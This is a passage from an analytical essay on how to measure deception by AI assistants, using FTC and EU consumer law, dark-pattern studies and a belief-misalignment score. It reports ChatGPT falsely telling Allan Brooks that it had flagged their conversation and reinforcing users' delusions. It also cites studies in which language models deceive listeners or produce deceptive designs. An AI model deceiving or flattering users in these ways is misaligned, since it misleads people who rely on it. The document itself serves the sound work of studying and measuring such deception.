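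The FTC holds that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if customers learn the truth before they buy anything. Encyclopedia salespeople, for example, used to get into people's homes by posing as survey researchers. A tester who asks users what they believe only at the end of a conversation would miss a false belief that influenced an earlier decision and was then corrected.

The FTC judges omissions roughly by whether they create a false belief or only leave a gap in knowledge. An omission is deceptive if the missing fact was needed to keep a claim, or a reasonable expectation, from misleading people, but not merely because consumers would have benefited from the information. Two cases from the 1970s show what this takes to prove. In one, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous users had treated them, and the FTC was willing to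 infer that some buyers would assume nothing unusual had happened to the car. In the other, a company sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and the FTC's lawyers argued that tourists would think Alaska Natives had made them. The Commission dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers assumed this, and it was unwilling to infer it from the goods themselves.

### When the FTC needs a survey

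These cases also show that the FTC rarely measures consumers' beliefs. When a claim is express, the words establish its meaning. When a claim is implied, commissioners often work out its meaning by reading the whole advertisement. If that reading is inconclusive, they need outside evidence, which can come from experts, consumers' testimony, surveys or copy tests, in which people look at an advertisement and report what they took from it. Even then, the FTC does not require "elaborate proof of consumer beliefs or behavior".

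This approach is quick and suits an agency that has to decide cases. It is weaker as a measurement because it replaces consumers' beliefs with an official's opinion of them. An LLM judge that labels an answer "misleading" has the same weakness. Both can be reliable where the words leave little room for doubt, as with ChatGPT's statement that it had triggered a flag manually. The Alaskan case is a better guide for the savings account recommended without mentioning its withdrawal fee. Whether the omission misleads depends on what people assume when they ask for a recommendation, so a tester would have to ask them, ideally with a control group that sees the fee mentioned.

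### The reasonable consumer

In a 1963 decision that it still quoted twenty years later, the FTC observed that bakers are not liable if "a few misguided souls" believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it, and a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". The FTC does not say how large a significant minority must be. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

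When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. Terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to promises of a cure, so an advertisement addressed to them must meet a stricter standard. The FTC also takes into account that doctors reading about a prescription drug can recognize more misleading claims than their patients can.

This test is harder to apply to an assistant than to an advertisement. An advertiser sends the same message to many people, while an assistant writes each message for one person, often after that person has revealed a good deal. By the third week, Brooks had told ChatGPT at length about his discovery and his distress. The relevant group could be all of ChatGPT's users, people in long and emotional conversations, or Brooks alone. Using all users would ignore what the conversation had revealed about him,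 and using Brooks alone would reduce the reasonable-consumer test to asking what one man believed. The middle option seems best. Testers could define the group by what the user has disclosed, show the exchange to a sample of people in similar circumstances, and count how many form the false impression.

### Materiality

A false impression matters to the FTC only if it is material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct. The FTC writes that "injury and materiality are different names for the same concept". A person who would have chosen differently without the deception has therefore been injured, even if the product was no worse and cost no more. The FTC also does not judge whether people's preferences are sensible. If buyers prefer one kind of product, a seller who passes off another kind as the one they want has misled them about something material, even if an expert would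 consider the two equally good.

Materiality is also a matter of likelihood, so the false belief need not change a particular user's choice. Under the FTC's test, a phony countdown timer is deceptive if it is likely to sway shoppers in general, even if one of them would have bought the mattress anyway. If the test required a changed choice, the same timer would be deceptive for some customers and not for others, depending on what they already planned to buy.

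The FTC often presumes materiality without evidence. It does so for express claims, for claims or omissions that significantly involve health or safety, and usually for information about cost or whether a product works. It also presumes materiality if the seller knew, or should have known, that a claim was false or that buyers needed the omitted information. Companies can rebut these presumptions. If no presumption applies, the FTC may look for a survey, credible testimony, or a price difference between products with and without the feature in question.

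Not all of these shortcuts carry over to assistants. Express claims are presumed material because the Supreme Court assumed that businesses promote what they think will interest consumers. Advertisers pay for every line and choose it carefully, whereas an assistant produces millions of sentences, most of which nobody chose to help sell something. A tester who presumed that every false statement by an assistant was material would therefore count many trivial ones. Claims about health and safety are presumed material because people care about these subjects, so that presumption applies to a chatbot's medical advice as well as to a pill advertisement.

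### Intent as evidence

The FTC does not have to prove that a seller meant to mislead anyone. In *Beneficial Corp. v. FTC* (1976), which the FTC cites in support of its test, a federal appeals court named "the likelihood or propensity of deception" as the criterion for judging advertising. The FTC still uses evidence of intent. If a seller intended to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that consumers who understood it that way were reasonable. If a seller intended to make an implied claim, the FTC infers that the claim was material. For example, American Home Products, which made the painkiller Anacin, wanted buyers to see its products as different from aspirin, and the FTC took this as a strong sign that the true ingredients would matter to them.

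For an assistant, the corresponding evidence would come from the company that built it. For instance, an internal plan to have the assistant talk people out of cancelling a subscription would suggest that the company expected this to work. Using this evidence would not require a theory of what the assistant wanted.

The speaker's state of mind does matter in the rules on opinions. The FTC generally leaves opinions alone if consumers understand their source and limits, but it can act if the speaker does not honestly hold them. It is unclear how to apply this test to an assistant that calls a laptop "the best choice for you". It is more practical to ask whether the opinion's basis is misrepresented, or whether the listener may reasonably take the opinion as a statement of fact. The FTC will generally treat an expert's opinion as fact, because people are entitled to rely on experts, and many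 users consult assistants in much the same way.

Another rule covers indifference to the truth, which philosophers found difficult. The FTC considers an objective claim deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it, because the claim implies that such a basis exists and so gives consumers who rely on it a false impression. Thomas Carson had to weaken the traditional definition to cover Michael, who vouches for a bridge without any opinion on its safety. The FTC could reach the same result without considering Michael's state of mind. The same reasoning covers ChatGPT's claim about the automatic flag, because a user would naturally but wrongly assume that ChatGPT could see such flags.

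### The European rules

EU law applies a similar test. Under Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if it is likely to give the average consumer a false impression "even if the information is factually correct". Either way, it must also be likely to lead the consumer to take a "transactional decision" they would not have taken otherwise. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, confirmed in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013) that a practice must meet both conditions to be misleading.

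The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The directive's preamble adds that this is "not a statistical test", so national courts use their own judgment to decide how that consumer would typically react. This test protects a misled minority less than the American rule does, unless the minority is a vulnerable group. If a trader can reasonably foresee that a practice will distort the behaviour only of people who are susceptible because of their age, infirmity or credulity, the court assesses the practice from the perspective of an average member of that group. Credulity could matter for AI assistants, since some users trust them far more than others do.

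A transactional decision is a decision about whether and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or about whether to exercise a contractual right. In *Trento Sviluppo*, the court extended the term to decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. The term does not obviously cover a user's decision to keep talking to a chatbot.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would change that. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, while keeping the existing rules on misleading practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the regulation would expressly count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. ChatGPT's assurances to Brooks could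 then qualify if they were likely to keep a user in the conversation, even though he bought nothing as a result.

Article 10 of the proposal would also prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 25 has a much narrower scope, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Article 25 binds only online platforms and exempts practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, though it is unclear whether an assistant's individual answers are part of its interface. A separate blacklist would ban ten dark patterns outright. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), these would include false claims that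 a product has almost sold out.

The proposal's treatment of vulnerability is more contentious. It would extend protection to people in a circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), a critique by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, stresses that these circumstances can be ordinary ones, such as exhaustion and loneliness. Many lonely users of a companion chatbot might not meet the proposal's threshold. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

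Unlike consumer law, the EU's AI Act also applies outside commerce. Its Article 5(1)(a), as summarised by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative, or deceptive techniques" with "the objective or effect" of materially distorting behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, cause a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and be reasonably likely to cause someone significant harm. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), as DLA Piper summarises them, it is enough that the system deploys the technique, and no human needs to have intended to deceive, despite the word "purposefully".

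While the law was still a draft, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that deception should instead mean an intentional act by the AI system. They defined intent through behaviour: the system has alternatives, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. This definition would have excluded honest errors, but it would also have required regulators to establish what a system predicts, which is one of the hardest things to find out about a language model.

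| Rule | Whom it binds | Effect it requires | Speaker's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's 1983 test | Businesses | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices | Unnecessary, but useful as evidence |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 6 | Traders | False or likely to deceive the average consumer, and likely to cause a different transactional decision | Not among the conditions |
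| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms | An interface that deceives, manipulates or otherwise distorts decisions | Not among the conditions |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Those who market, deploy or use AI systems | A different decision, with significant harm reasonably likely | An objective or an effect is enough |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposal) | Traders with an online interface | Likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise materially distort behaviour | Not among the conditions |

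The AI Act differs from the other laws in its harm threshold. The FTC treats a changed choice as the injury itself, so an assistant that lies about a discount can break its rules even when only a few dollars are at stake. The same lie would fall outside Article 5(1)(a). That threshold suits a ban on the worst practices, but it would make the article a poor general measure of deception.

### A company's claims and its assistant's claims

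A company can mislead people about its assistant, for example by advertising it as safer than it is. The assistant can also mislead a user directly, as when ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation. Only the second is deception *by* an assistant, but recent lawsuits tend to combine the two.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts under state consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The accusation of lying is mainly against the company. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said in a statement that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". She uses the advice as evidence that the company's safety claims were false.

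The suits also concern what ChatGPT says to users. The states allege that OpenAI designed it to be agreeable to win people's trust, and that it then reinforced their delusions, as the newsletter Platformer reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Reinforcing a delusion means sustaining a false belief, so this allegation is closer to deception by the assistant. OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Florida had already sued the company in June, and British Columbia followed in September. Brooks's own suit is a clearer example of a complaint about an assistant's statements, because his lawyers say ChatGPT itself lied to him.

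The two kinds of claim require different evidence. To test whether OpenAI misled the public about safety, the states need to know what the company promised and how often ChatGPT behaves dangerously. Users' beliefs about the content of its answers are largely irrelevant to that claim, so winning on it would not show that ChatGPT deceives the people it talks to.

The company can still be responsible for the assistant's statements. The FTC has long held businesses responsible for what their door-to-door salespeople say, and the EU directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on the trader's behalf. Selling the assistant can also be deceptive. In the FTC's view, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, and failing to disclose that it is unfit is a deceptive omission. A company that sold an assistant for medical questions, knowing that it often invented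 the answers, could be liable for the sale without anyone having to decide whether a particular answer was deceptive.

### Outside commerce

The advantage of a test that doesn't depend on the speaker's mental state is clearest when an assistant sells something. The FTC holds that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so a search engine deceives them if it hides that a company paid for a higher place. An assistant that recommended a hotel because the hotel had paid, without saying so, would raise the same issue. Every sentence about the hotel could be true, and the user would still have a false belief about why the assistant chose it. A tester could establish this from the payment and users' expectations, without asking whether the model understood that it was advertising.

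Suppose a user asks an assistant for the voter registration deadline, gets the wrong date and misses the election. The assistant caused a false belief that changed what the user did, and the result was more serious than an unexpected handling charge. But the decision was not about a product. The FTC's 2015 policy covers only commercial speech, and the EU directive does not cover practices that mainly serve purposes other than influencing transactions. The AI Act could apply, but only if the case involved a deceptive technique and significant harm was reasonably likely.

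If testers deleted the reference to products and counted any decision, the test would count every consequential error that a reasonable user believes as deception. In consumer law, the commercial setting helps justify holding someone responsible for a false impression, as intention does in philosophy. Sellers profit from their customers' mistakes, and they write their claims in advance and have time to check them, so it seems fair to hold them responsible even for honest errors. When an assistant gets a registration deadline wrong, its developer may gain nothing, and no employee sees the sentence before the user does.

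Market discipline is also weaker for assistants. The FTC is slower to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers want repeat customers and have little reason to mislead them. People use assistants every day, but they often ask questions because they cannot evaluate the answers themselves. A user who missed the deadline would find out, but one who received a wrong account of a historical event or a drug interaction might never discover the error, and so would have no reason to stop using the assistant.

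The reasonable-basis rule could partly replace the commercial setting, because it can be applied even when nobody is selling anything. If an assistant gives a wrong deadline and the user misses the election, the assistant had a basis for its answer if it copied the date from an outdated government page, but not if it made the date up. Records of the assistant's searches will often show which happened. When the assistant answers from its training, there is no such record, so testers have to examine the model itself to find out what basis it had for the answer.

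## How studies of websites and apps measured deception

The FTC usually judges one seller's advertising at a time. The 2019 study that introduced the dark-pattern definition was also the first large-scale attempt to apply it, covering thousands of shops. Its method works without evidence of what shop owners intended, but it doesn't measure what shoppers believed.

### The crawl of 11,000 shops

Mathur and colleagues used software to pick out 19,455 English-language shopping sites from a list of 361,102 popular websites. A crawler, a program that browses automatically, found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of those sites. A second crawler then chose a size or colour, put the product in the cart and went to the checkout without paying, saving text and screenshots on the way. In a test on 100 pages, it reached the checkout on 66.

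The crawl collected about 13 million pieces of text. Removing duplicates left 1.3 million, which an algorithm sorted into 10,277 clusters of similar wording. One researcher read the clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers then coded a sample of 200, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). After they settled their disagreements, one researcher coded the rest. The researchers found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the sites crawled. The true number is probably higher, because the analysis covered only text, and only on product, cart and checkout pages.

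The researchers then checked which of these designs made false claims, using different methods for different types of message. Their crawler revisited sites with changing messages, such as countdown timers, every four hours for five days. They combined the screenshots of each timer into a video to see what happened when it reached zero. They classed a timer as deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer was still available after the timer ran out.

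| Message | Number found | Check | Number classed as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 | Does the offer outlast the deadline? | 157 |
| Activity message ("35 people added this item to cart") | 313 | Does the page's code invent the names or numbers? | 29 |
| Low-stock message | 632 | Does the stock figure change between visits, and does the code generate it? | 17 |

The false timers were on 140 sites and made up just under 40% of all timers, although the 2021 review gives the figure as "over 40%". Across all types of dark pattern, the study found 234 deceptive instances (13% of the dark patterns) on 183 sites (less than 2% of the shops).

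False deadlines were easier to detect than false stock claims, so the table does not show that shops lie about deadlines much more often. Anyone who waits can see a timer restart. But an outsider cannot tell whether an activity message generated by a shop's own server is true, so the researchers skipped those messages. They also excluded stock figures that never changed between visits, which they considered unlikely to be deceptive, so they would have missed a shop that always claimed to have three items left.

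More importantly, the researchers didn't question any shoppers. They checked claims against facts and inferred that the false ones caused false beliefs. That inference is reasonable for a shopper who has never seen a timer restart, but *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* cites evidence that users have grown skeptical of scarcity messages. A shopper who ignores all timers has no false belief about a fake one. The 2019 figures therefore fit the FTC's "likely to mislead" standard better than they fit the study's own definition.

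Later studies have counted dark patterns in more places. *From Awareness to Action* (2023) cites an analysis of 240 popular mobile apps that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them. In 2024 the FTC and international consumer protection networks found at least one possible dark pattern in nearly 76% of the websites and apps they examined, according to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025). *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) describes a cookie-banner detector that matched human labels with 99% accuracy, and applies it to 14,000 websites. None of these figures is a rate of deception, because dark patterns include designs that pressure users without deceiving them. The detector's accuracy measures its agreement with the annotators, who did not report what visitors to the sites believed.

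Some studies do question users, but they test whether users recognise dark patterns. *Theorizing Deception* (2024) reports that 55% of participants in one study could not recognise dark patterns in a typical app, and that 59% in another correctly identified at least five across nine interfaces. Failing to recognise a dark pattern is different from holding a false belief. One person may see nothing wrong with a countdown timer and ignore it, while another may recognise it as a sales tactic and still think the offer ends tonight. To measure the belief, a researcher would have to ask users when they think the offer ends.

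### Asking people what a message means

Advertising regulators have long asked questions of this kind. *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes a case about Lean Cuisine frozen meals. Stouffer advertised that each meal had less than one gram of sodium. Labels usually give sodium in milligrams, and many consumers wrongly thought that a gram was less than 1,000 milligrams. The FTC alleged that the advertisements implied the meals were low in sodium. Stouffer replied that the advertisements claimed only that the meals had reduced sodium.

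The FTC's researchers showed the advertisements to women aged 25 to 54 who did most of their household's food shopping and had recently bought a frozen meal. They asked open questions first, to avoid suggesting an answer, and then asked about specific claims. Between 43% and 60% answered the open questions with "low" sodium, and only 5% to 14% gave an answer like "lower" or "reduced". Since some people say yes to anything, the researchers also asked about sugar, which the advertisements did not mention, and subtracted the yes answers about sugar from the yes answers about sodium.

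This is much better evidence than an official's reading of the advertisement, but it measures only the message people took from the advertisement, which they may not have believed. Testimony in the same case indicated that consumers thought Lean Cuisine was actually high in sodium. Someone testing an assistant should therefore ask users both what an answer claims and whether they think it is true.

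People may also have held the belief before they saw the advertisement. A control group can help researchers isolate the advertisement's effect. This group may see a "tombstone" advertisement (the original without the suspect claim), a different advertisement for the same brand, or no advertisement. Researchers then subtract the share of the control group who report the claim from the share who report it after seeing the original. In a case about Kraft's cheese slices, 47% to 74% of participants reported the disputed claims after seeing the challenged advertisements, compared with 0% to 30% after seeing a different one.

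Every kind of control can fail. In Stouffer's own test, the control was its advertisement without the disputed claim, but the rest still suggested healthy eating, and the judge called it "a control that assured the outcome". A control group shown no advertisement would hardly have worked for Kraft, because its campaign had already reached 95% of the US population an average of nine times in 1985.

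For interfaces, *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* proposes three sources for a neutral control: a design that regulation requires or users expect, the existing design with the suspect element removed, or a competitor's design for the same choice. The last option is risky if the whole industry uses deceptive designs. If every competitor's timer restarts too, the comparison will show no difference. Instead of choosing one neutral design, a researcher can also test many slight variations of a form and check whether the original is an outlier.

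Whether a design counts as deceptive depends on the threshold as well as the baseline. If 2% of people misunderstand the neutral form and 5% misunderstand the suspect one, the rate has more than doubled. That would meet a rule like Luguri and Strahilevitz's if it were applied to misunderstandings, even though the suspect form misleads only three more people in a hundred. An increase from 40% to 70% misleads thirty more people in a hundred but fails the doubling test. A regulator concerned about the number of people affected would therefore want the difference between the rates. The ratio is more useful for explaining an individual user's mistake.

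### One form, four tests

The test depends on what the researcher values. The 2021 review illustrates this with Trick Questions, which are forms whose confusing wording steers people into a choice. It applies four sets of values to the Virgin Active sign-up form and its two marketing boxes.

| Value | What the researcher measures | Evidence of a dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Individual welfare | How well people's choices match their preferences on this form and on a clear one | The clear form produces a significantly better match |
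| Collective welfare, such as trust in the market | Trust in such services before and after using each form | Trust falls significantly with this form but not with the clear one |
| Regulatory objectives, such as informed consent | What people think each option does | Few people answer correctly |
| Individual autonomy | Whether people notice that they have options | Few people notice |

Only the regulatory test directly measures false belief, and its result can differ from those of the other tests. A customer who notices both boxes but misreads the second passes the autonomy test and fails the regulatory one. A customer who misreads the form may still get the emails they wanted by luck, in which case the welfare test would record no harm.

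The 2019 study did not class Trick Questions as deceptive, even though it describes users who "erroneously believe" that their choice matches their preferences. Because the boxes on such a form do exactly what the text states, a researcher who revisits the page will not find a false statement and has to ask people what they understood.

### Whether designers' intentions can be known

None of these tests requires evidence about the designer, and some researchers consider this omission a mistake. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) uses intent to separate deceptive patterns from "anti-patterns", which are flaws caused by inexperience, such as using a mobile layout on large screens without adapting it. Philosophers similarly use intent to separate deception from error.

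Evidence of designers' intent is hard to find. Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää (2026), in *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns*, show that researchers often assume intent without evidence. One workshop description stated that dark patterns are generally defined as intentional and cited three studies, none of which had investigated designers' intentions. The reviewers also criticise a definition that applies "regardless of designer's intent" for offering no empirical support. That criticism is less convincing, because such a definition needs no evidence about intent.

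The few studies that have examined designers' motives found that some designers gave in to pressure from clients or managers, some thought they were improving the user's experience, and others lacked the skill to see what their designs would do. It is also unclear whose intent should count. "The designer" could be one person, a team or anyone responsible for the decision, and a California rule refers instead to the intent of the business. Evidence of intent is occasionally clear. Mathur and colleagues found that the company behind Boost, a plug-in that could generate fake orders, advertised this feature on a page titled "Fake it till you make it". This is evidence of the company's intent, but each shop that installed the plug-in may have had its own reasons.

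Software can now produce such designs without a person choosing them. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four language models write the code for 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as deal banners and cancellation pages. Human annotators found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of them. The share was 52.5% even when the prompt mentioned nobody's interests, and it rose by 15.8 percentage points when the prompt listed business goals such as maximising sales. The study defined "deceptive" broadly, and the most common type was the use of colour to encourage a click, which need not cause a false belief.

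The researchers also asked each model to explain its design, and used the explanations to infer intent when a design's appearance was ambiguous. The explanations helped the annotators, for example by revealing that a sign-up box would pop up uninvited. They are weaker evidence of intent, because the same model writes them and they may not describe what produced the design.

### Judging a design by what users expect

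Users' expectations offer a way to judge a design without knowing its maker's motives. Caragay, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Dark Patterns*, divide software into "concepts", which are familiar units of function such as a shopping cart or a subscription. They then distinguish three versions of each:

- The expected concept is how the user thinks such things work, based on past experience.
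- The observed concept is how this one appears to the user to work.
- The implemented concept is how it really works.

Under one definition, a design is dark if the observed or implemented concept differs from the expected one in a way that benefits the owner at the user's expense. For example, Sports Direct, a sportswear shop, added a $1 magazine to customers' carts without telling them. Grove Collaborative, which sells household goods, starts customers with 13 suggested items in the cart, but labels them clearly and sends reminders before each monthly shipment. Some reviewers still call it sneaky because they expect to fill a cart themselves. StitchFix also chooses products for its customers, but it starts with a style quiz and explains that stylists will pick the clothes. None of about 200 reviews accused its software of deception.

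The most useful comparison for measuring deception is between the observed and implemented concepts, because a gap between them means that the user is wrong about what the software does. A Sports Direct customer who has not noticed the magazine is wrong about what is in the cart, whereas a Grove customer who sees the 13 items may be annoyed but is not mistaken about them. Expectations also matter, because people use them to fill in what a page leaves out. Most customers expect a shop to add shipping at the end, so a first total without it need not mislead them, but few would expect ProFlowers's "Care & Handling" charge.

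This lets researchers decide which omissions mislead, provided they know what people expect. Caragay and colleagues inferred these expectations mainly from existing software. One researcher described a standard shopping cart after studying shopping platforms and design advice, and another checked the description against 20 leading shopping sites, all of which matched. This is good evidence that carts work alike, but only indirect evidence of what users think.

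Expectations also vary between cultures. An American may feel cheated when a restaurant charges for table water, while a European would expect the charge. Once a bad practice becomes standard, users expect it, and the framework no longer gives grounds to condemn it. If every timer restarted, shoppers who knew this would not be deceived, but a newcomer to online shopping still could be.

### What carries over to assistants

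Thousands of people can see the same false timer on a website, but an assistant's answers vary from one conversation to the next. Researchers can still label those answers, as DarkBench, a test for dark patterns in chatbots, does, but they also have to estimate how often a false claim occurs. *Deception at Scale* used six versions of each design because earlier work had found that six captured most types of deceptive design. Six answers are too few to estimate how often an assistant makes a particular false claim. If the claim appears in 5% of its answers, there is about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) that six independent answers will all omit it. A tester would need 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

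The method used for timers works best for claims about what the assistant has done or will do. If it promises a reminder at nine o'clock, a tester can wait until nine and see whether it arrives. But a user cannot see what the system does outside the chat, just as the 2019 crawler could not see inside a shop's server. Allan Brooks therefore could not check whether ChatGPT had reported their conversation.

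Testers could also use tombstone controls. They could keep a conversation unchanged up to a certain answer, then show some people the original answer and others a version without the suspect claim. For Brooks, the second version would omit the statement that ChatGPT had triggered a flag manually. But if it still mentioned automatic flags, readers might still conclude that OpenAI had been alerted, and the control would fail as Stouffer's did. Adding a correction would avoid this, but testers could not then separate its effect from the effect of removing the false claim. The readers would also be judging someone else's conversation, without having spent hundreds of hours in it as Brooks had.

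Users' expectations are harder to apply to assistants because assistants are new, and Caragay and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot judge an unfamiliar concept. But assistants often use familiar concepts. People who report a message in an app expect the report to reach a moderator. ChatGPT described a reporting function that matched this expectation, but no such function existed. The framework is less useful when an assistant misstates a drug interaction, because the user is then mistaken about medicine rather than about how the software works.

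Finally, nobody at OpenAI chose the sentences Brooks read, so there is no designer to interview about them. But companies choose how to train an assistant and what standing instructions to give it, and testers can vary those instructions, as the study of shopping components did. Testers could ask an assistant the same questions about cancelling a subscription, with and without an instruction to retain customers, and compare how often it makes false claims. If it made them more often with the instruction, that would be evidence that the business goal causes false claims, regardless of what, if anything, the assistant intends.

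## Measuring whether the assistant left the user with a false belief

Advertising surveys usually question people only after they have seen an advertisement, but a tester can ask an assistant's user what they believe both before and after a conversation, and check both sets of answers against the facts. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) turns this comparison into a score called belief misalignment, which measures how much further from the truth a listener's beliefs are after a conversation than before it. Like the dark-pattern definition, the score depends on what the listener comes to believe, regardless of what the speaker intended.

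### How the score works

The researchers had pairs of language models talk to each other. One model, the speaker, had private information and often a reason to distort it. The other was a simulated listener that was not told to suspect the speaker. The table gives the average score of eight models that were not told to deceive.

| Task | The speaker's aim | Example of a fact | Average score (0 to 1) |
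|---|---|---|---|
| House showing | Get a buyer to come and see a house | The house has a garage | 0.42 |
| Nutrition | Get a patient to adopt habits that raise energy levels | Herbal tea boosts energy | 0.40 |
| Charity | Get a donor to give away some of a $2 bonus | The charity has already helped 100 children | 0.53 |
| Deal or No Deal | Win the best share of some books, hats and balls | How much the speaker values each item | 0.30 |

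Each fact counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The listener's belief in it is a number between 0 (certain that it is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). The score is

(1/n) × ( ‖φ − b_after‖₁ − ‖φ − b_before‖₁ ),

where φ is the list of true values, b_before and b_after are the listener's beliefs, and n is the number of turns the speaker took. To work out each distance, take the gap between belief and truth for every fact, ignore its sign, and add up the gaps. A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

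In one sample dialogue, a buyer initially believes that a house is big, has a garage, a basement and a backyard, and is in a quiet neighbourhood. The house has no garage or basement, so the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the truth is 2. The seller answers honestly over three turns and the distance falls to 0, which gives a score of (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. An earlier measure called deceptive regret adds up all changes in belief, whatever their direction, so it gave this honest seller a high score.

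In the mathematical model behind the score, a naive listener assumes that each statement is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.1, a listener who was undecided about whether there is a garage becomes 90% sure there is one when the seller mentions it. In the experiments, a language model read the dialogue and guessed what the listener believed about each fact. The prompt asked for a whole number, and every belief in the sample dialogues is either 0 or 1, so these guesses don't record partial doubt.

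To check the score, 20 people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 dialogues, 15 from each task. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.738 for deceptive regret and 0.584 to 0.672 for three measures based on an LLM judge's assessment of the speaker's statements. The lead over deceptive regret is small for a sample of this size. If each dialogue counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. The correlation is evidence that the score tracks what people call deceptive when they read a transcript, but the raters did not take part in the dialogues, and none of them reported what they would have believed as the buyer or the donor.

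### What the published scores mean

Across the four tasks, the eight models averaged 0.41. The paper's better-known figure, that models deceive in 26% of turns, matches the average of an LLM judge's verdicts on individual turns and does not measure the listener's beliefs. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral, which are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how often current assistants mislead people.

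Even for those models, 0.41 is hard to interpret. Raw scores on the house task ran from about −1 to 0.5, and the researchers converted them to a scale from 0 to 1 without explaining how. If the conversion was linear, a raw score of zero, which means the listener became neither more nor less accurate, would become 0.67. Without special instructions, no model averaged more than about 0.67 on the house task. In that case, the buyers would have finished most of these conversations better informed than they started.

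The same problem affects the paper's main result. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning, penalising it when the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth. It scored 0.11 on the house task, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, which they report as a 77.6% reduction in deception. But a percentage reduction only makes sense on a scale with a meaningful zero. For the same reason, 10°C is not half as warm as 20°C. The drop is large however it is interpreted, but it is uncertain whether it would carry over to human buyers or other subjects, because the researchers trained and tested the model on the same task with simulated listeners.

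A deception score should rise when a model lies on purpose. On Deal or No Deal, an instruction to lie raised the scores of six of the eight models. On the house task, it lowered the scores of four, and one Llama model fell from 0.68 to 0.47. An instruction to be honest raised five scores, including Mistral's, from 0.30 to 0.56. The researchers suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest may have added so many caveats that they confused the listener. Errors in recording the listener's beliefs seem at least as likely, because it would be strange for an honest account of five simple facts to leave a buyer worse informed than a dishonest one.

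### What one number can hide

Even with perfect records of belief, the formula can miss a deception. Suppose a user asks an assistant about a savings account that pays 4% interest, has no debit card and charges for withdrawals. The user knows none of this. The assistant correctly states the interest rate, wrongly states that withdrawals are free, and leaves out the card. A naive listener with ε at 0.1 would end up with these beliefs:

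| Claim | Truth | Belief before | Belief after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account pays 4% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It comes with a debit card | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Withdrawals are free | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | | | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The correct answer about interest cancels out the wrong one about withdrawals, so the score is zero even though the user is now 90% sure of something false.

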